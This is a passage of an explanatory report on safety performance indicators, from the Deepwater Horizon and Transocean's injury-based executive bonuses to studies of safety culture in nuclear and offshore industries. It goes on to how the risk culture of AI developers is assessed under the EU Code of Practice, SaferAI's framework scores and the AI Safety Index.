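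That afternoon the crew spent nearly four hours pumping mud to a supply ship, which made it hard to tell how much was coming out of the well. The mudlogger then on duty had complained about this without success. One of the visitors, an experienced driller, talked to a worker who was transferring the mud. According to Hopkins, the visitor asked about the risks to the worker but didn't question the transfer itself. The well wasn't flowing yet, so stopping the transfer wouldn't have prevented the blowout. But if a senior manager had objected, the crew might have been more careful about interfering with the mudlogger's monitoring again that evening.

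### What BP and Transocean counted

BP seems to have learned part of the lesson of Texas City. The Maroon Book, its annual figures for its Gulf of Mexico managers, included gas releases, oil spills and leaks for 2009, with 26 leaks in BP's own operations and two in its contractors'. But the lines for overdue inspections and tests, assessments of major accident risks, and action items from those assessments had no numbers. The book also left out kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well, although several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced them.

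The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reviewed the performance contracts of BP staff connected to the well. The contracts included injury rates and tasks such as completing training, but no goals for improving process safety. BP's vice president of drilling had several cost-cutting targets, and his predecessor testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009.

In July 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf, BP chief executive Tony Hayward told employees that the company's safety record had been improving before the accident, citing falling rates of injuries and deaths. Two months later, BP's internal investigators recommended indicators that suited drilling much better, including exceptions to the company's drilling rules and overdue maintenance on blowout preventers.

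Transocean relied heavily on a program that required every worker to fill out a card each day about something safe or unsafe a colleague had done. As at Texas City, workers mostly noticed what was easy to see, such as missing safety glasses. Some hesitated to write cards because they had seen people fired over them, and others wrote pointless ones to meet the daily quota. Crew members told investigators that safety meetings dealt with how many cards people had filled out rather than what was on them.

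Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had noticed the problem. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers, "I am not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He thought the existing ones just counted incidents in different ways. Newman suggested asking each rig's manager how many jobs had started without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero, and then he would ask how they knew. The second question is a good way to test an indicator, because a manager could answer it only by going out on deck to look.

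### Why a leak comes too late

Small leaks at a refinery happen often enough that their number can be tracked as a safety indicator, and most do no harm. When oil and gas escape from a well onto a drilling rig, the crew may have only minutes to act. Hopkins pointed out that earlier work on process safety indicators had not focused on blowouts, and that drilling needed its own indicators.

Kicks give an earlier warning. When one happens, the mud has failed as a barrier, and safety depends on the crew noticing quickly and closing the blowout preventer. A failed pressure test is also a warning, because it means the cement or another barrier may not hold.

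In November 2011 the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) published Report 456, which applied API's four tiers to oil and gas production. The tiers fit a production platform fairly well because, like a refinery, it has pipes and vessels that can leak. For drilling, companies still had to work out what belonged in Tiers 3 and 4. Oil and Gas UK, a trade body, drafted more specific guidance, with Tier 3 categories for well design, equipment, control of work and staff competence. The table applies the tiers to wells and is based mainly on the CSB's analysis and the Oil and Gas UK draft.

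| Tier | At a refinery | At a well | On the Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large leak or explosion | Blowout | April 20, 2010 |
| 2 | Smaller leak | Smaller release of oil or gas | No example in the CSB's chapter on indicators |
| 3 | Equipment running outside safe limits | Kick, failed barrier test or faulty emergency equipment | A kick on March 8, 2010, and three leaks in an emergency system of the blowout preventer |
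| 4 | Share of alarm tests done on time | Share of changes to critical equipment with a risk assessment | Four of ten changes to the blowout preventer called for one |

Transocean's rules required a risk assessment for every change to the blowout preventer, so the Tier 4 record is bad. In three of the ten changes, made between 2006 and 2009, the crew dealt with a leak in the emergency system by switching the system off. BP approved 13 exceptions to its own drilling rules for this well. That number is harder to interpret because some of the rules didn't suit deepwater wells, so other wells may have needed similar exceptions. The CSB also admits that it chose its examples with the benefit of hindsight.

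Kicks are easier to compare across companies than most Tier 3 events because they happen to drillers everywhere. Transocean recorded 71 in 2009 across about 130 rigs, or roughly one per rig every two years. That is enough to show a trend for the company but not for a single rig. The count also depends on geology, since some wells are much harder to drill than others. In its own report, Transocean suggested measuring the volume of fluid that enters the well before the crew shuts it in, which is a better measure of the crew's performance because a crew that reacts quickly lets in less.

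Kicks are rare on any one rig, so each is worth investigating. The Deepwater Horizon's crew responded slowly to a kick on March 8. According to a presentation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP investigated only the geology, to reduce lost drilling time, and Transocean apparently changed nothing in response.

Transocean had an even closer warning in December 2009. A crew on one of its North Sea rigs was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test when mud overflowed onto the deck. The crew managed to close the well. On April 14, 2010, Transocean warned its North Sea crews not to become complacent after a good test, but Hopkins found that the warning apparently never reached the Deepwater Horizon. BP's refineries had missed the lessons of Grangemouth in much the same way.

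A crew can't use even a good record of past kicks to see what is happening in the well now. In 2001 the Norwegian oil company Statoil distinguished slow-moving measures, such as audit results, from measures of a barrier's condition in real time. On the night of April 20, the flow out of the well was the real-time indicator that mattered most, and the crew's other work had made it impossible to read.

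### Transocean's "best year in safety"

In April 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, as measured by its injury rate and a second rate based on the severity of incidents. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked for the figures behind this. In its reply, Transocean (2011) listed its injury rates and employee deaths since 2000. The last four years look like this:

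| Year | Recordable injury rate | Employee deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 |

Over four years, the injury rate fell every year while deaths rose. This doesn't establish that a lower injury rate makes deaths more likely, because the period is short and Transocean also grew through a merger. Between 2003 and 2007, both figures had generally fallen. But 2010 had the lowest injury rate of the 11 years and tied for the most deaths.

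The severity rate should have been a better measure, since Transocean designed it to reflect how badly an incident could have hurt someone. The company gave each incident a score, from 1 point for first aid to 30 for a death, and calculated the number of points per 200,000 hours worked. The Deepwater Horizon scored 383 points in 2010, which gave the rig a rate of 677.7. But Transocean's employees worked about 40 million hours that year, so the rate for the whole fleet was only 35.35. Without the Deepwater Horizon, it would have been about 33.5.

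The target was 38. Under this formula, Transocean would still have met it if another 17 employees had died. The formula excluded the two people killed on the rig who worked for other companies.

Safety made up a quarter of the executives' target bonus, split equally between the two rates. Transocean (2011) explained the calculation to the regulator in August. The injury rate narrowly missed its target and earned 95.2% of the target payment for that part. The severity rate beat its target and earned 134.8%. The average was 115%, so the formula set a larger safety bonus than in a normal year.

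The board's pay committee then cut the injury part to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the safety bonus to 67.4% of its target. The committee had been stricter in the two previous years, paying no safety bonus for 2008, when two employees died, and no bonus of any kind for 2009, when four died. For 2010, it noted that the executives had kept the company financially flexible during a difficult period.

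The five executives received $898,282 in bonuses, according to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011). After a public outcry, Transocean said it regretted the "insensitive" wording of its safety claim, as gCaptain reported, and the executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to the families of the dead.

### Should pay depend on safety numbers?

The argument for including safety in bonuses is that executives will otherwise be paid only for profit and speed. Hopkins found that bonuses constantly pressured both BP and Transocean staff to save time and money. Texas City's rate of closed action items fell after BP dropped it from the bonus formula, which suggests that pay can also change behavior. Transocean's pay committee added that withholding bonuses after deaths would show employees the company was serious about safety.

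In their 2015 book *Risky Rewards*, Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue that bonuses do affect what managers pay attention to, and that the usual schemes draw attention toward profit and injury rates and away from rare disasters. They favor bonuses that direct attention to major hazards. An annual bonus based on accidents does this badly, because a company can neglect its blowout preventers for years before an accident happens, and its executives will collect the safety bonus every year until then.

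The amounts tied to safety can also be too small to matter. Newman, who became Transocean's chief executive in March 2010, had a $900,000 salary, a target bonus of the same size, and $5.4 million in long-term awards that depended on the share price. The safety part of the bonus was worth $225,000 at target, or about 3% of the total package.

The shares themselves were to some extent a safety incentive, because a disaster can wipe out much of their value. Half of the target bonus for 2010 depended on cash flow, and that half paid nothing. Long-term awards based on shareholder returns from 2008 to 2010 also paid nothing. The financial measures reduced executives' pay more than the safety formula did, though the blowout may not have been the only reason for the poor results. But these losses came after the deaths, and a manager can't tell from a falling share price which barrier needs repair.

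A better scheme would base pay on the condition of the barriers and have outsiders check the figures. Rewarding crews for having few kicks would be dangerous, because it would give them a reason not to report kicks. It would be safer to reward them for detecting and stopping kicks quickly, since the rig's instruments record much of what happens and a crew would gain nothing by pretending that a small kick was normal.

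## Do the indicators predict accidents? Tests in chemical plants, nuclear power and offshore oil

Leaks rose at Texas City before the explosion, and Transocean's injury rate fell while more of its employees died. But people looked closely at these records only because of the disasters, so the records don't show how many other companies had equally alarming figures and no disaster. To find out, researchers have to compare many sites, most of which will never have a serious accident.

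### What a clean year shows

Suppose a site averages 0.5 serious accidents a year. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is

P(no accidents) = e^(−expected number of accidents)

where e is about 2.718. For this site the chance is 61%. If the danger doubles, to an average of one accident a year, the chance of a clean year is still 37%.

An inspector might start by giving each of these two rates a 50% chance of being the true one. After a clean year, the probability that the site has the lower rate is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.37), or 62%. The inspector would need six clean years in a row to be 95% sure, and the staff and equipment might have changed by then.

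Disasters like Texas City are far rarer. If the inspector is choosing between a rate of one disaster every 100 years and one every 50, a clean year raises confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 50.25%. Reaching 95% would take almost 300 clean years. A disaster in the first year would make the higher rate about twice as likely as the lower one.

Researchers can partly get around this by pooling many sites or by studying something more common than a disaster, such as a leak or an emergency shutdown. The second approach works only if the more common event is related to disasters.

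### Injury rates and chemical accidents

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested whether plants with fewer worker injuries also have fewer chemical accidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires plants that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents. The researchers matched 1,086 of these plants to their injury and illness records for 1996 to 2000. In those years, 53 of the plants had a serious chemical accident, one that killed someone, damaged the environment, forced people to evacuate or shelter, or caused at least $100,000 in damage.

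The plants with serious accidents had lower injury rates than the others, at 2.62 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers compared with 3.46. This may be because industries with many injuries often hold fewer dangerous chemicals. Poultry processors, for example, injure many workers but store relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants injure fewer workers but store more of these chemicals.

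To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each plant a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the reporting threshold had to double to reach the largest amount the plant held, then added up the counts. A plant with four times the threshold of one chemical and twice the threshold of another would score 2 + 1 = 3.

After accounting for the hazard score, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and serious accidents (p = 0.091). If there were no relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 9% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. For the more common accidents that injured someone, the p-value was 0.14. Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed to have more of these accidents, so a very high injury rate may be a warning sign even if a low rate doesn't mean a plant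 is safe.

With only 53 plants in the serious group, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. It also compared injuries and accidents over the same five years, so it didn't test whether one predicts the other. But the lack of a clear link is more convincing because a worker hurt in a chemical accident could count in both sets of records, which should have made the two rise together.

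Elliott and colleagues suggest that a company might be good at preventing injuries but bad at preventing chemical accidents because preventing injuries soon lowers the cost of workers' compensation, whereas the savings from preventing a chemical accident are uncertain and may be years away.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

The injury rate is also a noisy measure of personal safety, which it is supposed to track. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates the range of true rates consistent with a company's record. One injury in 200,000 hours gives a rate of 1, but the 95% range runs from 0.18 to 5.66.

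For the hypothetical refinery with six injuries in 800,000 hours, the same formula gives a range of about 0.7 to 3.3 around its rate of 1.5. That range includes the private industry average of 2.3, so the refinery may be no better than average. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million working hours, or 150,000 full-time employees working for a year.

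The researchers also analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate could reasonably predict its future rate. Most of the ups and downs in a company's rate are therefore weak evidence of whether its precautions have changed, though this doesn't mean that injuries have no causes or that precautions are useless.

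Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths either, but deaths are rare, so a real association would be hard to detect. The report gives neither the number of deaths nor a margin of error. The study also concerns construction, where most fatal hazards involve personal safety, so it can't show whether injury rates predict explosions.

The report's description of the data also contains an error. It gives a total of 3.26 trillion working hours, which over 15 years would require about 109 million full-time workers. Ten construction companies can't have employed that many people. Perhaps the true figure was in billions, which would mean about 109,000 workers. The calculations for a single company's range don't depend on this total, so they still hold.

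### Heinrich's triangle

Both studies are evidence against the usual reading of Heinrich's triangle, that preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers assumed these ratios were roughly fixed.

The fixed ratios do not hold in general. A poultry plant and a petrochemical plant have very different ratios of minor injuries to serious chemical accidents. A company can also change the ratio at a single site by preventing only the minor injuries.

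The idea of shared causes is easier to defend for a single hazard. A worker who slips on an icy ladder may get a bruise or break his neck, and clearing the ice prevents both. Similarly, a badly fitted seal might release a little gas or a lot. This is the best argument for counting leaks, but even leaks have different causes. People working on the equipment played a part in almost 60% of leaks on Norway's continental shelf. If a company taught its maintenance crews to work more carefully, its leak count might fall a lot while its pipes kept corroding.

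For this reason, Røed, Vinnem and Nistov argue that a company has to know why leaks happen as well as count them (*Artikkel om årsakene til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel*, a study of the causes of Norwegian offshore leaks).

### Safety culture and nuclear plants

Safety culture surveys have done better in tests than injury rates, though mostly at predicting injuries. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarizes three reviews that pooled earlier studies. The average correlations between survey scores and accidents or injuries ranged in strength from 0.22 to 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share about 5% to 15% of their variation.

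Morrow and colleagues at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety organization, tested whether such surveys also track the safe operation of a nuclear plant. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, of whom 48% responded, and received 2,876 usable responses.

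They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. The table shows the results for seven of them. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be slightly stronger than 0.25 to be statistically significant.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
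|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the 11 correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, so 13 are unlikely to be due to chance, although some of the measures overlap.

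Morrow and colleagues emphasize that the injury rate was the only measure with no significant correlation with the overall survey score in either year. That fits the distinction between personal and process safety, but the evidence that the injury rate differs from the other measures in this way is weak. Its correlation of −0.25 in 2011 narrowly missed significance, and two of the survey's nine parts correlated significantly with that year's injury rate.

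The survey also shows which statements are worth including. Nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which averaged 6.54 out of 7 as a group and correlated with few of the performance measures. Statements about whether people at the site promptly identified and reported problems, which the researchers called "questioning attitude", were more useful. Sites that scored badly on these had more safety complaints to the NRC in both years. Staff may be more candid about their colleagues than about themselves.

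The researchers got stronger results when they used all nine parts of the survey together, but with nine predictors and only 63 sites, some of the fit is bound to be due to chance. The nine parts accounted for 48% of the variation in the next year's complaints, or 39% after a standard correction for chance fit. For the next year's emergency shutdowns, the correction lowered the figure from 20% to 6%.

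None of these is a measure of nuclear accidents. An emergency shutdown usually means that something unexpected happened and the plant responded as designed, so it is closer to API's Tier 3 than to Tier 1.

### Safety climate and offshore leaks

Norwegian researchers have been able to study events closer to a disaster. In 2000 Norway began RNNP, a program to track the level of risk in its oil industry. Companies, unions and the government take part. Nistov (2012), in *Statement from the Norwegian Oil Industry Association (OLF)*, said at the CSB's hearing in Houston that the industry had traditionally relied on data about injuries that made people miss work. RNNP also covers events that could lead to a major accident, such as leaks of oil and gas. The regulator, Havtil, puts the data into a statistical model that shows how each type of event contributes to the risk, according to its *RNNP and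 major accident risk*.

The program also surveys everyone who works offshore, so researchers can compare what workers think with how often their installations leak. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) found significant correlations between the number of leaks and measures of safety climate. Earlier attempts to find the causes of such events in these data had been inconclusive. The new study may have succeeded because it was the most extensive so far, but repeated attempts also make a chance finding more likely.

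Another study, of a single oil company, makes chance a less likely explanation. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compares survey answers from 2,188 people with the leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse survey scores had more leaks over the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the differences in leaks than technical indicators did. With 28 installations, a simple correlation has to be about 0.37 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the relationship was probably at least moderate, although significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true strength.

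Bergh (2017), in *Occupational health psychology and management*, reports a similar result for an indicator of stressful working conditions at a Norwegian oil company. In an analysis that also included each installation's weight, age and number of potential leak points, only the indicator of working conditions significantly accounted for differences in leaks. Age and equipment probably matter too, but a comparison within one company may include too few installations to detect their effect. The result still suggests that companies could learn something about leaks by asking about workload and support as well as attitudes to safety.

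### Do bad attitudes cause leaks?

In the 2011 study, installations with worse survey scores had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Careless habits may cause leaks, leaks may make workers think less of their company's safety, or something else may cause both. At a refinery like Texas City, old pipes and a small repair budget would produce leaks and frightened workers even if attitudes made no difference.

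If low scores go with more leaks, an inspector can use them to decide which platform to visit, whatever the explanation. But a company deciding how to spend its money needs to know why the two go together. If worn-out pipes cause both the leaks and the low scores, a course on safety attitudes might raise the scores without stopping any leaks.

The nuclear study has the same problem. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so many of that year's shutdowns and errors had already happened when staff answered. The results for 2011 are better evidence, but a plant with problems one year is likely to have problems the next, so managers could predict them without a survey. A better test would compare plants that had the same record the previous year, to check whether those with lower survey scores did worse afterward. Morrow and colleagues didn't do this, and they make no claim about cause. They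 recommend repeating the survey over several years.

There is some evidence that survey answers do more than reflect past accidents. One of the three reviews separated studies that asked about earlier accidents from those that recorded accidents after the survey. If accidents mainly affected attitudes rather than the other way around, the correlation should be stronger in the first group. It was weaker, averaging 0.22 compared with 0.35 in the second group, but the second group had only six studies.

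Investigators of major accidents often blame safety culture more confidently than correlational studies do. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor. Investigators can trace how particular decisions led to an accident, which a correlation can't show. But they already know the outcome when they judge those decisions, and they rarely examine similar plants that had no accident.

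### What people don't report

Underreporting can distort these tests in either direction. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2023) lists it among the problems with injury rates. If fear of reporting keeps the rate low at badly run sites, a real relationship between injuries and major accidents could disappear from the data. This is another reason the result of Elliott and colleagues doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

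Fear can also hide a relationship between safety culture and incidents. Workers at a site with a poor safety culture may give it low scores in an anonymous survey but be afraid to report small leaks, which makes the site's incident record look better than it should. Researchers who find more reported incidents at sites with low scores may therefore underestimate the connection.

The most trustworthy tests use outcomes that are hard to hide, such as emergency reactor shutdowns, or chemical impurities, which staff measure routinely. In the nuclear study, both correlated with survey scores in both years. Complaints to the NRC are harder to interpret because they come from the same workforce that answered the survey, and because a large number might mean either that a plant has serious problems or that its staff are willing to speak up.

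The average also depends on whose answers it includes. Skogdalen (2011), in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, reports that managers of Norwegian offshore installations viewed safety more favorably than the rest of the staff. The Baker Panel's survey showed a similar difference at BP's refineries.

### Davis-Besse and the NRC's indicators

The NRC judges nuclear plants by combining indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, with its inspectors' findings. Every quarter it assigns each plant to one of five levels of oversight. Plants at the lowest level get routine inspections, while those at higher levels get extra ones and, in the worst case, an order to shut down. If four or more findings within 12 months point to the same underlying weakness, such as poor work planning, the NRC considers whether the plant has a wider problem.

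In 2010 the average level was 1.29, so most plants were at the lowest level. That is the right result if most plants are safe, but it also means we can learn little from the levels about how most plants differ.

Damage discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 is a hard case for any system of this kind. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked onto the head of the reactor vessel, its steel lid, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the hot, pressurized water inside.

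Most of the performance measures in the nuclear study would be poor at detecting damage like this. Corrosion can continue for years without shutting down a reactor, injuring a worker or reducing the plant's output. Postponing an inspection can even improve the output figures, because the plant keeps running. API's Tiers 1 and 2 likewise miss slow leaks at refineries.

Inspection findings could reveal the corrosion only if somebody looked at the metal. A plant with no findings may be in excellent condition, or its inspectors may have looked elsewhere. A survey might pick up workers' unease about neglected maintenance, but it wouldn't show that the reactor lid needed checking. The most useful indicators would have been whether staff had cleaned and inspected the whole lid on schedule and what they found. To choose those indicators, somebody would have had to recognize that leaking acid could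 destroy the lid, and HSG254 recommends that kind of analysis.

### What the tests support

The table summarizes the evidence for four kinds of indicator.

| Indicator | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 1,086 chemical plants and ten construction companies | A low rate is not evidence that a plant is safe from major accidents |
| Survey of safety culture or climate | 63 nuclear sites and two Norwegian studies of leaks | Low scores go with more leaks and shutdowns, but the cause is uncertain |
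| Leaks and other precursors | Used in these studies as a substitute for major accidents | Counting them is sensible because they can lead directly to disaster, but their predictive value is untested |
| Share of safety work done on time | No direct test in these studies | Its value depends on whether the work prevents accidents |

The gap in the last row matters because companies rely heavily on such figures. A researcher could test them by collecting several years of records from a few hundred plants and checking whether the plants with more overdue inspections later had more leaks. API's standard definitions of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events would make the leaks easier to count, but companies keep most of their inspection figures private.

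In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) propose judging companies by how well they control hazards with enough energy to cause serious harm. Inspectors can check these controls far more often than accidents happen, so the results would depend less on luck than an injury rate does. Researchers would still have to show that companies with better results later have fewer deaths.

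Even an indicator that passed such a test would raise many false alarms. In the study by Elliott and colleagues, about 4.9% of the matched plants had a serious chemical accident within five years. An indicator that flagged 80% of the plants that later had an accident and only 20% of the others would be much better than any indicator in these studies. At that accident rate, among 1,000 plants, it would flag about 39 of the 49 that later had an accident and 190 of the 951 that didn't.

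Only 17% of the flagged plants would go on to have a serious accident, compared with about 1% of the rest. A regulator with too few inspectors should visit the flagged plants first. A manager at a flagged plant would be wrong to ignore the warning, even though most plants with the same warning never have a serious accident.

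## What is measured today about the organizations that build advanced AI

The operator of a nuclear reactor has to show regulators in advance that it is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should apply the same rule to companies that build advanced AI. Under this principle, which the paper calls affirmative safety, a developer must show that its activities are safe, instead of others having to show that they are dangerous.

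Under this proposal, a regulator would list the disasters it wanted to prevent and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The paper's example is 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from biological weapons made with AI, without specifying whether that means per year or per model. The developer would submit technical evidence about how its models behave, how they work internally and how it trained them. It would also submit operational evidence about the organization's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

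Wasil and colleagues model their approach to assessing safety culture on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends teams of outside experts into nuclear plants. The teams watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organization's past decisions. A regulator could require AI developers to get "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors who use similar methods.

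A culture score can't show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. The nuclear study linked survey scores to events such as emergency shutdowns, which are far less serious than the disasters this regulator would worry about. It would also be hard to check whether the scores mean anything, because with 12 AI developers, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant. The nuclear survey's correlations with shutdowns were well below that.

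A better reason to ask for a score is that it would help the regulator judge the rest of the evidence. The regulator would rely heavily on tests that the developer's own staff ran and reported. If those people are afraid to report bad results, or have learned that managers ignore them, the technical evidence is worth less.

### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The measures in use today fall well short of an IAEA visit. The closest thing to an official list of indicators is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists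 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

Signatories promise to promote a healthy culture around "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has reproduced online, lists seven example indicators of such a culture. Two of them are that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks" and that "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". Because these are only examples, a company could apparently comply without ever running a survey.

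The table lists paraphrases of all seven. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds.

| Sign of a healthy risk culture | What someone could count | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders explain the safety framework to staff | Share of staff who attended a briefing | Whether the leaders follow it themselves |
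| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Written objections and replies | Objections that nobody dared to make |
| Risk assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence | Bonus rules and reporting lines | Informal pressure |
| Surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns, know how to do it and understand the framework | Share of favorable answers | Whether raising a concern changes anything |
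| Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Reports received and share resolved | Whether the response was good enough |
| The company informs workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Yes or no | Whether workers trust the policy |
| The company doesn't retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities | Complaints of retaliation | People who stayed silent out of fear |

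The drafters were right to look for active use of the reporting channels, since few reports may mean only that workers don't know about a channel or don't trust it, as with BP's hotline. The last sign doesn't clearly include protection for staff who talk to an outside evaluator, which became an issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

The survey example also leaves out whether staff expect the organization to act on their concerns. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that in the annual staff survey of England's National Health Service, 71.5% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8% believed their organization would act on patient safety concerns. The charity Patient Safety Learning points out that in the following year's survey, 39% of staff did not agree that they received feedback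 about changes made after reported errors and near misses. An AI developer that asked only whether staff felt comfortable speaking up could get a good result even if most of them thought it was pointless.

The results of the English survey are public. Under the EU Code, developers keep records of how they manage risks and show them to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, criticizes this limited disclosure because it makes outside scrutiny harder. The oil industry's API RP 754 requires each refinery to give its employees the results in all four tiers. The Code's measures on documentation and transparency contain no such duty, so a developer could survey its staff without telling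 them the results.

Near misses get similar treatment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines them much as the oil industry does. But its incident rules ask for data on them only in a serious-incident report, and only if the developer has noticed a pattern connected to that incident, so under those rules the AI Office would learn about the near misses after the serious incident had happened.

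### Scoring the safety frameworks

Most internal records are private, so outsiders mainly rate what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the company.

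A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% if it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by importance, and each group made up a quarter of the total. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, with group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion from across the frameworks would score 54%.

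The table shows six of the criteria for governing the company.

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies at 10% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | 2 |
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 9 |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 9 |
| Risk culture | 75% (NVIDIA) | 8 |
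| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% (Anthropic and G42) | 7 at most |

The report gives eight for the last row, but it also lists four companies at 75% or more and OpenAI at 25%, which leaves at most seven. Most companies describe how they will decide whether to release a model, but far fewer describe who would check that decision or how an employee could object to it.

The higher scores for risk culture include NVIDIA's 75%, which it earned by describing safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and attention to risk in daily work. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got 50% for writing that it might survey employees about their views on important future developments in AI. Neither the training nor the survey would reveal much about whether staff would report a dangerous test result.

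Stelling and colleagues emphasize that they scored published documents and that a company's conduct may be better or worse than those documents suggest. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. The scores also don't reflect whether a process is good, so a company can earn points for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

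BP might have done well on a test like this before the Texas City explosion, because its written rules covered trailers, supervision and startup reviews, even though staff didn't follow them.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclose this possible conflict of interest.

Under California's SB-53 law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The threat of fines should make companies follow their frameworks more closely, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

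### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. In its newest edition, from July, outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Ten were about sharing information, nine about current harms and only four about governance and accountability. The best governance grade was a B, and four companies failed.

Anthropic scored 2.66 overall (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. On the usual American scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, so Anthropic and OpenAI each narrowly missed the next grade up. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

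xAI's failing grade is hard to square with its fairly good marks from SaferAI for risk culture and for protecting staff who speak up. The likeliest explanation is that the two ratings measure different things, since the Index also counts evidence such as current harms. Someone who saw only one of them could come away with the wrong impression of how well xAI manages its risks.

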